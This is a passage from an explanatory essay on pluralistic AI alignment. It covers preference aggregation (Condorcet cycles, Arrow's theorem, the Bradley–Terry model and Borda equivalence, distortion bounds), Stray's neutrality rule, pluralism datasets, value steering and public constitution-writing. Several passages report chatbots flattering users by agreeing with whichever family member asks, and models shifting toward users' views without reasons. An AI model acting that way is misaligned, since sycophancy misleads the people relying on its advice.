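But the system could not exaggerate the risk of a fall to persuade the father to leave, even if the lie would probably save his life. Kazeev and Phan treat honesty as a strict limit because a system optimized only for outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own good, just as a system trained on approval learns to flatter them.

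They accept that these limits can conflict. If a law requires a system to leave something out, the system should omit as little as the law allows and say so where it can. If the law requires a false statement, the system should decline to discuss the subject. If declining is also illegal, the developer has to obey or leave the market.

### Whether the floor is neutral

Kazeev and Phan concede that any defence of their floor comes from a particular tradition, but they reply that each part of the floor can be tested against something other than popular opinion. Accuracy depends on the facts, competent advice on its results, honesty on whether a statement matches the model's own estimate of what is true, and lawfulness on whether people apply rules predictably. Attitudes to gender roles have no comparable external test.

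This difference is real, but it doesn't make the requirement of competence neutral. To judge whether advice about the father was competent, someone has to decide whether success means fewer falls or more years in his own home. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal decides this, and that choosing a disputed goal is a legitimate matter of values. The user here is the daughter, so the requirement leaves open whether her goal or her father's should count.

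The honesty rule puts honesty above kindness whenever the two conflict, but some people would rank them the other way round. It also forbids answers that are "strategically incomplete". Marta's reference for Paul showed that people who agree she mustn't mislead the charity can still disagree about how much she should tell it without being asked. The rule is less absolute than it sounds, since Kazeev and Phan would let a system write a persuasive sales pitch, though not a fake testimonial.

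Lawfulness is the least neutral requirement in practice because laws vary so much. Parents may legally hit their children in more than 130 jurisdictions, and 67 countries criminalise sex between people of the same sex. Judges could apply such laws quite predictably. Kazeev and Phan want AI to reject caste segregation and domestic violence, but it isn't clear that their four requirements exclude both. Evidence of injury may count against violence, but someone could support caste segregation without making a factual error. Rejecting it seems to require a commitment to equality, which the requirements don't include.

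But a rule can deserve support without being neutral. Whichever value the daughter puts first, she needs to know how likely a fall is. People with different priorities therefore share a reason to want accuracy and honesty, so these two parts of the floor may be among the principles Gabriel hoped people could agree on. The case for the other two is weaker, because people would first have to agree on the goals and the laws.

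### Letting users see the disagreement

Suppose the son also consults the chatbot, and it agrees with him as it did with his sister. Both become more confident without having heard the other's argument. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) that the usual tests of pluralism can miss this failure.

Researchers commonly distinguish three aims for a pluralistic model. Overton pluralism means presenting the range of reasonable answers, steerable pluralism means adopting a chosen perspective, and distributional pluralism means giving answers in the same proportions as a population would. If 60% of users put safety first and 40% put independence first, a chatbot that agreed with each user would match those proportions exactly, but no user would see a view other than their own.

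Vishwarupe and colleagues want a system to do three things during a conversation. It should make clear that other reasonable views exist when it expresses a view on a disputed value, and point out when the user's view conflicts with those views. It should change its position only when it gets a new reason, such as the news that the father has already fallen twice, not because the user repeats herself or sounds annoyed. They call this last behaviour repair, and think preference training discourages it because people tend to reward replies that give in to them.

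Researchers devised a score for how models revise their answers and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (198 samples) and GPT-4o (100 samples). On questions about disputed values, both models tended to shift towards the user's view, and their revisions scored low on whether they were based on reasons. The test was small and newer models have replaced both, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is now.

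Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to decide which reasons count as good. If the daughter were choosing her own career and kept saying that security mattered most to her, her insistence would be evidence of what she values. On Chang's view, committing herself to security could also give her a new reason to choose it. But her insistence that her father's safety matters most gives the chatbot no evidence of what matters most to him.

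There is also a commercial obstacle because, as Kazeev and Phan note, people will abandon an assistant that scolds them for one that doesn't. But an assistant can point out a disagreement without scolding. The chatbot could give the daughter the information she asked for, mention that some families in her position would put the father's wishes first, and suggest that she ask him what he would miss most if he left.

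## Mathematical results on combining conflicting rankings

Suppose the company behind the chatbot decides to follow its users' combined preferences. It shows them three replies to the daughter. Reply A stresses the father's autonomy, reply W stresses his well-being, and reply T stresses the family tradition that children look after their parents at home. Everyone ranks the replies in one of three ways.

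| Group | Share of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy group | 40% | A | W | T |
| Well-being group | 35% | W | T | A |
| Tradition group | 25% | T | A | W |

### A majority against every reply

A beats W by 65% to 35%, because both the autonomy group and the tradition group prefer it. W beats T by 75% to 25%, and T beats A by 60% to 40%. The majorities form a circle even though each person's own ranking is consistent. Whichever reply the company picks, most people would have preferred a different one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

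The company could hold a vote between two replies and then a vote between the winner and the third, but the order of the votes would decide the result. If the first vote is between A and W, A wins it but then loses to T. If the first vote is between W and T, the final winner is A, and if it is between T and A, the final winner is W.

If only first choices count, A wins with 40%. The Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, gives each reply 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. A's average is 0.40 × 2 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.05 points. W gets 1.10 and T gets 0.85, so W wins, partly because only a quarter of people put it last.

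If the company drops T, only two replies are left, so a first place earns 1 point and a second place 0, and A wins by 0.65 to 0.35. Nobody has changed their mind about A and W. W was ahead before only because so many people ranked it above T.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule for combining rankings could avoid such problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions, which in plain words are:

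- **Any rankings:** the rule works whatever rankings people have.
- **A proper order:** the result always runs from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never in a circle.
- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the combined ranking.
- **No dictator:** there is nobody whose preferences always prevail.
- **Independence:** the combined order of two options depends only on how people rank those two against each other.

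Arrow proved that if there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting on each pair can fail to give a proper order. The points rule always gives one, but it breaks independence.

Strictly speaking, independence concerns changes in people's rankings, not the removal of an option. Suppose 10% of people, a quarter of the autonomy group, move T up to second place and W down to third. They still prefer A to W, so A still beats W by 65% to 35%. But W's average falls to 1.00 and T's rises to 0.95, which puts A in the lead with 1.05.

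These people might only be pretending to dislike W to help A. The trick can backfire. If the whole autonomy group tried it, T, the reply they like least, would win with 1.25. Borda is said to have answered the objection that people could misreport their rankings by saying that his scheme was for honest people.

### What the theorem does not prove

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can meet the other conditions for every possible set of rankings, not that majority preferences usually form a cycle. The political scientist William Riker took the theorem to show that there is no coherent "will of the people", but majority voting works for some sets of rankings. If the tradition group had preferred W to A, for example, W would have beaten A by 60% to 40% and T by 75% to 25%.

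In 1948, the economist Duncan Black proved that majority voting produces a consistent ranking whenever an odd number of people judge the options along a shared scale, such as cost, and like an option less the further it is from their favourite point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's rankings closer to this pattern.

One can also reject a condition, and independence is the easiest to doubt. T was a real option, so the fact that 75% of people prefer W to T seems relevant to how good W is.

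The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that the theorem doesn't apply to a person weighing autonomy, well-being and tradition, even though that person is also combining several rankings. Her reason was that a moral value, unlike a person's preferences, can rank a given set of options in only one way, so a method of weighing values doesn't have to work for every possible ranking.

### Measuring how strongly people feel

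Arrow's rules use only rankings. He thought it made no sense to add up the strength of different people's preferences, because nobody could say how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh another's. The company could still ask for marks out of 10.

| Group | A | W | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy group (40%) | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Well-being group (35%) | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Tradition group (25%) | 1 | 0 | 10 |
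| Average | 4.05 | 4.10 | 5.85 |

T now wins easily, although the rankings are the same as before. The tradition group may care far more than the others, or its members may just use more of the scale, as some people do in surveys of values. If the company stretches everyone's marks to run from 0 to 10, the averages become 4.25 for A, 5.50 for W and 4.25 for T, and W wins again.

The economist Amartya Sen showed that knowing how strongly each person feels doesn't by itself get round Arrow's result, because the strengths must also be comparable between people. Another approach is to have people grade each option, using words such as "good" and "poor", and rank the options by their middle grade. This meets versions of all five conditions, but the grades may also not be comparable, since one person's "good" may be another's "acceptable".

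### How preference training pools judgements

Preference training usually collects choices between two replies, not full rankings, and the company uses these choices to give each reply a score. The standard method relies on the Bradley–Terry model:

**chance that a person picks X over Y = e^(score of X) ÷ (e^(score of X) + e^(score of Y))**

Here e is about 2.72. Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a reply that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance. A computer finds the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. The company then trains the chatbot to give high-scoring replies without changing its writing too much.

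The model treats disagreement between people as if it were one person changing their mind. In the example nobody changes their mind, but the records show only that A was chosen over W 65% of the time. If people compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.13 for W, 0.07 for A and −0.20 for T.

| Comparison | Actual share | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over W | 65% | 48% |
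| W over T | 75% | 58% |
| T over A | 60% | 43% |

Each prediction is about 17 points too low, because no set of scores can reproduce a circle. W gets the highest score even though most people prefer A.

W also won on points, and this is no coincidence. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when the differences between people are hidden from the training process, the scores put replies in the same order as the Borda count. A short proof appears in a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Applied to the example, it runs as follows:

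1. A reply's points are the shares it wins against each of the others, added up. For W, that is 0.35 + 0.75 = 1.10.
2. When the scores fit as well as possible, the predicted shares add up to the same total. For W, they are 0.52 + 0.58 = 1.10. If they didn't, raising or lowering W's score would improve the fit.
3. A reply with a higher score always has a higher predicted total.
4. So the order of the scores is the order of the points.

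The proof assumes that the company knows the true shares for every pair and can give each reply any score. In practice, a neural network has to estimate scores for replies that nobody has compared. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write an enormous variety of replies. The theorem is therefore better evidence about the direction training pushes a model than about any particular answer.

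### What the points rule does to a chatbot

The Borda count tends to reward replies that few people strongly oppose, which may suit a chatbot that serves everybody. Critics say it favours bland answers over distinctive ones. It can also reject a reply that a majority prefers to each of the others. If 60% of people ranked three replies A, W, T and 40% ranked them W, T, A, a majority would prefer A to either alternative. But with two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third, W would win with an average of 1.4 points to A's 1.2.

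This method is also sensitive to near-copies. Suppose the company adds a slightly reworded version of W, and people like both versions equally. The shares each reply wins now add up to 1.70 for A and 1.60 for each version of W, so adding the near-copy puts A in the lead. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models readily produce such paraphrases.

Their survey also describes how many companies record only which reply the majority preferred in each pair. This changes the voting rule, because the scores then depend on how many contests a reply wins, not on the margins. In the example, each reply wins one contest, so all three would tie.

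More seriously, the method can overlook a minority with a great deal at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for American students applying to college, most of whom have high incomes. The high-income students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a government grant for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If 80% of students each lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% each gain 20, mentioning it benefits students by 3.2 units on average, but it loses the vote by four to one.

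Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank replies correctly by average benefit from such comparisons, however many it has. They also found that ordinary training does get the order right when people's opinions vary around the average in the same way for every reply. They warn that giving full weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous, since the people with the strongest feelings aren't always the ones with the greatest need.

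### How far average welfare can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how large the loss can be. They assume that each person gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each reply, and they define a method's distortion as:

**distortion = best possible average benefit ÷ average benefit the method achieves, in the worst case**

A distortion of 2 means that people might get only half the benefit they could have had. Unlike the people in the example, theirs do waver, and they choose more reliably when the difference in benefit is large. A number called β measures how reliable they are. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

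**(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β))**

| β | Chance of picking a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

More reliable choices make things worse because they reveal less about how strongly people feel. Someone who wavers picks her favourite more often when it matters more to her, so how often she picks it shows the strength of her preference. If she always picked it, her choices would show only her ranking.

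The proof relies on a population in which the comparisons contain no useful information. Suppose β is 5, and about 20% of people get a benefit of 1 from one reply and nothing from the others. The remaining 80% get 0.1 from each of the other replies and nothing from that one. The minority nearly always choose their reply, while the majority choose against it only 62% of the time because they hardly care. These effects cancel out, so every pair of replies splits 50–50. No method can identify the better reply from these comparisons, although its average benefit is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

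The upper limits in the last column apply only if there is no limit on how far training can move the chatbot from its original behaviour. When the company restricts this, as it normally does, the worst case for standard training can grow exponentially with β, and if the company selects the comparison pairs in certain ways, the worst case has no limit.

A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest possible distortion with or without the restriction. It looks for a mixture of replies that no other mixture would beat on average, instead of giving each reply a single score. In the father's case, the mixture is A 50% of the time, T 30% and W 20%. W, the winner on points, appears least often, and two families with the same question could get different advice by chance. Many people would find that hard to accept in a decision about a parent's home, even if it is good for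 average welfare.

These figures describe the worst populations mathematicians can construct, not how actual chatbots perform. They also rest on the assumption that a benefit of 1 means the same for everybody, though Arrow thought it impossible to compare benefits between people in this way.

The loss can be much smaller with real preferences. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to systems that can give different users different replies, with the same guarantee for every group the designers name in advance, even if the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

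### Several scores in place of one

Another approach keeps the disagreement instead of averaging it away. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training several scoring functions, each with a weight. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of replies, the total weight of the functions that favour one reply matches the share of people who prefer it.

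In the example, three scores that follow the three groups' rankings, with weights of 40%, 35% and 25%, match every share exactly. The researchers measure error as the average squared gap between the weights and the shares. If the reply with the top score always counts as the one chosen, the best single score ranks the replies A, W, T and has an error of 0.18. Two scores, ranking them A, W, T and W, T, A, can reduce the error to 0.03.

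This comparison makes the single score look slightly worse than it is. If the company interprets it as a set of probabilities, as in the Bradley–Terry model, its error in the example is also about 0.03. But training pushes a chatbot towards whatever scores highest, so in practice the order of the scores matters a great deal.

Halpern and colleagues proved that a small set of scores can always come close to calibration, and that the number needed depends on how much error the company will accept, not on how many people it consults. There is no known efficient way to find a perfectly calibrated set, even for a single question. They also showed that a company can remove scores that differ wildly from most people's views without losing much accuracy.

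They then trained sets of eight scores on each of four collections of comparisons, three of which used human judges. Between two and four scores were enough to beat the best possible single score, again evaluated by always choosing the top-scoring option, and the gains from adding more scores faded after about six.

The scores don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people. If every pair of replies splits 50–50, half the population might rank them A, W, T and the other half T, W, A, or half might rank them W, T, A and the other half A, T, W. The comparisons are the same in both cases. The company must also decide how to use the scores. It could show the user a reply from each, let her choose one, or draw one at random according to the weights. These options correspond roughly to Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism, respectively. For highly contested subjects, Halpern and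 colleagues think a neutral answer may be better than any of these.

### Maximum equal approval

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a rule for choosing a neutral answer, called maximum equal approval. As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their view, and the percentage who say so should be the same on both sides. Researchers can check this with a survey.

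Under Stray's rule, a chatbot's answer can change people's minds as long as both sides consider it fair. He rejects the simpler idea that a neutral chatbot should never change anyone's mind. A company that trained a chatbot to have no effect on opinions might end up with one that hid good arguments.

Suppose people disagree about whether families should ever move an old person into care against his will. The company surveys those who put safety first and those who put independence first. The results below are invented.

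| Reply | Approval, safety side | Approval, independence side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for moving him | 80% | 30% |
| Argues for letting him stay | 35% | 78% |
| Gives both cases equal space | 66% | 64% |
| Gives both cases but dwells on falls | 76% | 60% |
| Declines to discuss it | 45% | 45% |

Declining to discuss the issue produces perfectly equal approval, but giving both cases equal space is more popular with both sides. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, therefore consider only replies on the Pareto frontier, which rules out declining, and choose the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides. Here that is the equal-space reply. Choosing it lowers average approval slightly, since the reply that dwells on falls averages 68% against 65%. The rule also gives both sides equal weight regardless of their size, which protects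 a minority but lets a small group count for as much as a large one.

When there are few replies to choose from, favoring equal approval can mean choosing a reply that pleases fewer people. If one reply had approval of 50% and 49% from the two sides, and another had 90% and 48%, the rule would pick the first, although the second would please far more people on one side and almost as many on the other. The rule also doesn't require that anyone be very satisfied. In the research proposal *Politically Neutral AI*, Stray (2025) counts it as an advantage that the rule still identifies a fair answer when no answer is popular with both sides.

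Stray and colleagues tested the rule on 20 divisive issues in the United States. They asked 7,434 people how much they approved of AI-written replies and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. Every issue had a reply that averaged above 0.60 on both sides. A reply with one short paragraph for each side won on 60% of the issues, averaging 0.68 among people on the more conservative side and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side.

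People liked these balanced replies less than replies that argued only for their own side, but the average loss was under 10%. The loss was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% for people on the conservative side of the abortion question. The researchers attribute such losses to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. After reading a balanced reply about school vouchers, one participant objected that "There are not two sides of this coin".

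## Trials of systems built for people with different values

Stray's rule is to find one reply that people on both sides call fair. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out the three broader aims that researchers now commonly distinguish: Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism.

### One question, three kinds of reply

Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers. It is named after the "Overton window", political scientists' term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large share of people would agree with it. A steerable model can adopt the perspective of a culture, a school of thought or a single value, and its answers must follow faithfully from that perspective. A distributional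 model gives each answer in the same proportion as a particular population would.

Suppose a woman asks whether her elderly father should move into a care home. In an invented survey, 50% of people would keep him at home with a visiting carer, 40% would move him and 10% would leave him at home without help.

| Aim | What the chatbot replies |
|---|---|
| Overton | Describes all three arrangements and the main reasons for each |
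| Steerable | Recommends the care home if the daughter asks for an answer that puts security first, and his own home if the son asks for one that puts self-direction first |
| Distributional | Recommends a visiting carer to half the families who ask, the care home to 40% and no help to 10% |

The Overton reply does little to help a daughter who has to decide by Friday, because it lists considerations without ranking them. Someone also has to decide which answers are reasonable. If many people wrongly believed that falls rarely injure old people, the chatbot might present that belief as one side of an open question. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, but note that models at the time did this badly.

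The steerable reply risks flattery. If the daughter asks for an answer that puts security first, she may get her own opinion back with better arguments. A chatbot that knows only the father's age and religion might stereotype him by guessing his wishes from those. A chatbot might also recommend the care home for reasons unrelated to the daughter's values, and then fail her on the next question. Nobody would notice the problem from a single reply. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found something similar when it tested whether models follow an organisation's way of making decisions. In one domain, models reached about equally accurate decisions even though they differed greatly in how well they followed the organisation's approach.

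Distributional pluralism suits a researcher who wants to try out a survey before paying for one, but it is an odd way to give advice, because the answer each family gets is random. One family in ten would read that a man who forgets his tablets needs no help. Harmful opinions also come up often if they are common. The proportions depend on the population too, and people over 75 would probably answer differently from people with ageing parents.

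Sorensen and colleagues accept that one model may not be able to meet all three aims. For example, a chatbot that always describes every arrangement can't also recommend the care home to exactly 40% of families.

### Does training narrow the range of answers?

Sorensen and colleagues suspected that standard training makes models less distributional, meaning that their answers match the spread of a population's answers less closely. They gave several models questions from international opinion surveys before and after this training, and compared the models' answers with people's using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of answers have identical proportions and grows as the proportions diverge. The distance from Americans' answers rose for every model, from between 0.36 and 0.43 before training to between 0.41 and 0.56 afterwards. Americans' answers were closer to Japanese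 people's answers, at a distance of 0.26, than to any model's.

These models, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3, are now several generations old, but Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found a similar narrowness in 21 later models. They surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries, and these people's preferences varied substantially more than the models' replies did.

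They also found that the usual way of collecting preferences can't correct the problem, because raters choose between replies that are too similar. If both replies about the father recommend a visiting carer, a rater who would have chosen the care home can't show it. More raters, or more varied ones, wouldn't help. The team therefore built the Community Alignment dataset, a new collection of preferences for developers who want to train models on a wider range of views. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* does not recommend that models follow every preference they learn to represent, and mentions keeping personalisation within bounds.

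An earlier dataset, PRISM, covers more countries in less depth. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recorded 8,011 live conversations between 21 models and 1,500 people from 75 countries, and linked each person's ratings to their background and stated preferences. PRISM averages 20 people per country, compared with 3,000 in the five-country survey, so it is better suited to studying how individuals differ than to comparing nations. The five-country result is also limited, because it compares people with models and doesn't separate disagreement between countries from disagreement within them. In Fischer and Schwartz's surveys of values, differences within countries accounted for much more of the disagreement.

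Training that narrows a model's range of answers can still show each reader more views. Suppose a model answers a disputed question with "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time before training, and always gives the case for both afterwards. Its answers no longer vary, but each reader sees two views instead of one. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) sorts replies into yes, no, both and other. A review, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), reports the view that standard training is compatible with Overton pluralism because long conversational replies usually include a few perspectives.

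Some researchers train systems directly to present all the reasonable perspectives rather than only a few. In a system called Modular Pluralism, separate models represent different communities and another model summarises their responses. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to produce the whole range by itself.

### When raters disagree

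Developers who train models on ratings must decide what to do when the raters disagree. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how much this decision matters. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five replies that a model without safety filters had written to prompts about gender. Participants rated each reply on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings.

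About three people rated each reply, and they disagreed in 85% of cases. When a rater found a reply emotionally aware, the same rater also called it toxic 21% of the time.

| Group | Compared with | Difference in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | 18% lower for toxicity, 21% lower for stereotyping |
| Conservatives | Liberals | 27% higher for emotional awareness, 28% higher for sensitivity |
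| Black participants | White participants | 44% higher for emotional awareness, 58% higher for sensitivity |
| People aged 51–60 | People aged 18–30 | 41% lower for helpfulness |

The effects are smaller than these percentages suggest. The percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the scale. In that case, if a woman had a 50% chance of rating a reply at or above a certain level of toxicity, a man would have about a 45% chance.

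People within a group also disagreed a good deal. Within each of the groups that Ali and colleagues used for training, agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is no more than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model trained to answer "as conservatives would" would therefore give an average view that many conservatives don't share. These figures support the stereotyping objection, which applies to any system that treats a demographic label as a set of values.

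The researchers trained seven open models on the ratings of one group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings were about 5 points more emotionally aware than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings were about 5 points more emotionally aware than those trained on Black participants'. One plausible explanation is that conservative and Black participants had already found the replies more emotionally aware, so training on their ratings changed the models less.

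How the researchers handled disagreement made a bigger difference. The table shows how far each method reduced the models' toxicity.

| What the models learned from | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating for each reply | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

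Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful information that developers wrongly discard as noise. But averaging the ratings worked almost as well, even though an average doesn't preserve each person's view. An average does reflect a strong objection. If three people rate a reply's toxicity 1, 1 and 5, the majority rating is 1 and the average is 2.3. The advantage over majority voting may come mostly from counting such objections. Only about 15% of the replies had unanimous ratings, so the models trained on those may have done poorly because they had too little to learn from.

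The study also found trade-offs between aims. Models trained only to be less toxic improved by 0.243 on toxicity. Models trained to be both less toxic and more emotionally aware improved by 0.159, a third less, and were no more emotionally aware than models trained for either aim alone. The training method mattered even more. Direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model using pairs of better and worse replies, reduced toxicity about eight times as much as another method did. The difference between the two methods, 0.139, was four times the difference between training on women's and men's ratings. A company's choice of training method, which outsiders would not notice, could therefore affect its model more than its choice of whose ratings to use.

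Ali and colleagues also argue that inclusive training makes models safer, so developers need not choose between inclusion and safety. Their evidence comes from GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that scored all the trained models' replies and agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The study started from the finding that men and women judge toxicity differently, but it measured success by a single judge's standard. Keeping disagreement made the replies less toxic by that standard, but the people whose dissenting ratings went into the training might not agree that the replies had improved.

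### Turning a value up or down

A developer could let each user choose which values a model stresses and how strongly, instead of combining people's ratings. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this and for checking whether it works.

Measurement was the first difficulty. When they asked several models to score texts for a value from −10 (strongly opposed) to 10 (strongly supportive), the models disagreed about whether the score should be positive or negative 48% of the time. Models agree better about which of two texts supports a value more, so VALUEFLOW relies on rankings:

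1. Collect about 10,000 texts for each value and have language models compare them, mostly in pairs.
2. Find the scores that best explain all these comparisons, and put them on the scale from −10 to 10.
3. To measure a new reply, mix it with five reference texts spread across the scale and have a model rank the six. Do this three times.
4. Give the reply the score that makes the three rankings most likely.

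The calculation uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model of preference training from pairs to longer rankings. Each text has a strength, equal to e raised to the power of its score before rescaling, and:

**chance of a ranking = (strength of first ÷ total strength of all) × (strength of second ÷ total strength of those left) × ...**

If three texts have strengths of 6, 3 and 1, the chance of ranking them in that order is 6/10 × 3/4 = 45%. Ranking reduced disagreements about sign from 48% to 29% and matched human labels on 84% of pairs, compared with 77% for direct scoring. Even so, a score for one short reply about the father could easily be wrong.

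To steer a model, Kim and colleagues tell it to answer as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something. Their measure of success is:

**steering gain = score of the steered reply − score of the model's ordinary reply**

One study instructed ten models to favor or reject particular values, using 500 prompts and 32 values, including all of Schwartz's. Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 changed their replies a lot in both directions. Claude Sonnet 4 and Phi-4 changed little, especially when told to reject benevolence or universalism. Some values were hard to shift in nearly every model. Support for conformity hardly changed, and support for hedonism was easy to increase but not to reduce. Support for security mostly went down, because the models' ordinary replies already supported it strongly. A user who asks for more emphasis on security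 might therefore notice little change, while one who asks for less could get a very different answer.

Models followed instructions less closely when the instructions conflicted. Kim and colleagues gave models targets for five values at once, with one strongly positive, two slightly positive, one slightly negative and one strongly negative. The strongly positive value dominated. When models had to support universalism strongly and reject benevolence strongly, they mostly ended up neutral about benevolence. The two values are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, so the models behaved much as his theory would predict for people, but someone who wanted an unusual combination of values would not get it.

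The researchers then tested whether value profiles help a model predict opinions. They built profiles for 22 groups of Americans from 5% of a survey's data, and had three models predict each group's most common answers. Compared with only naming the group, using the profiles raised accuracy from 56.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3, from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4 and from 56.8% to 59.1% for GLM-4. Phi-4 improved most on religious groups, from 44.5% to 57.4%, but got worse on regional ones.

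Critics of steering fear that a model will treat everyone in a group alike, and this test rewards that. A model that gave every Catholic the most common Catholic answer would get a perfect mark. The steering gain has a similar flaw, since a reply scores higher the more strongly it voices the chosen value, even if it omits all the opposing considerations. It measures obedience, so a model that flatters its users would score well. Kim and colleagues themselves warn that people could use steering to amplify harmful ideologies. Given that risk, Claude's reluctance to reject benevolence looks like a safeguard, though it might frustrate a user who wanted help understanding a ruthless negotiator.

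### Asking the public to write the rules

Steering gives each user a different model, but somebody still has to set the rules that apply to everyone. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let members of the public draft them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults submitted 1,127 statements proposing rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and demands that training couldn't meet, which left 275 statements.

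Software sorted the participants by their votes into two opinion groups. The researchers then ranked the statements by a measure called group-aware consensus:

**consensus = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree**

A rule that 95% of the first group and 30% of the second support scores only 0.29, well below the cut-off of about 0.72, even if the first group is so large that most participants support the rule. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. This objection is weak for the two large groups, since the formula gives each of them something close to a veto, but it's a reasonable worry for smaller minorities. A rule that 90% of each group supported would score 0.81 and pass, regardless of how it affected the other 10%.

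Participants agreed on most statements, and about half the ideas in their constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public's constitution put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and more often described what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models were equally good at mathematics and general knowledge, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while the other declined to answer.

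In this exercise, the public chose the values but did not do the hardest part, which is ranking them. Huang and colleagues included each principle separately and left the model to resolve conflicts between them.

OpenAI's exercise came closer to measuring priorities, because it asked about particular replies. According to *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each read 5 to 20 sensitive requests, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained their choices. A version of GPT-5 ranked the same replies by OpenAI's published rules, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

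OpenAI acknowledges that its rules leave room for interpretation and that the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences. Some of the agreement in the 80% figure may therefore reflect that earlier training rather than the written rules.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Participants also showed substantial support for political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of mass individual targeting. It put off a decision on erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research.

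A critic could say that this process gave the public no power, because OpenAI decided which advice to take. OpenAI says that changes are less likely the higher a rule stands in its hierarchy, and it didn't ask participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant. On tailored political content, OpenAI can fairly reply that someone who ranks four replies to one request doesn't see what would happen if a campaign made the same request a million times. But that is a reason to show people the wider risks and ask them again, and OpenAI did neither before it decided.

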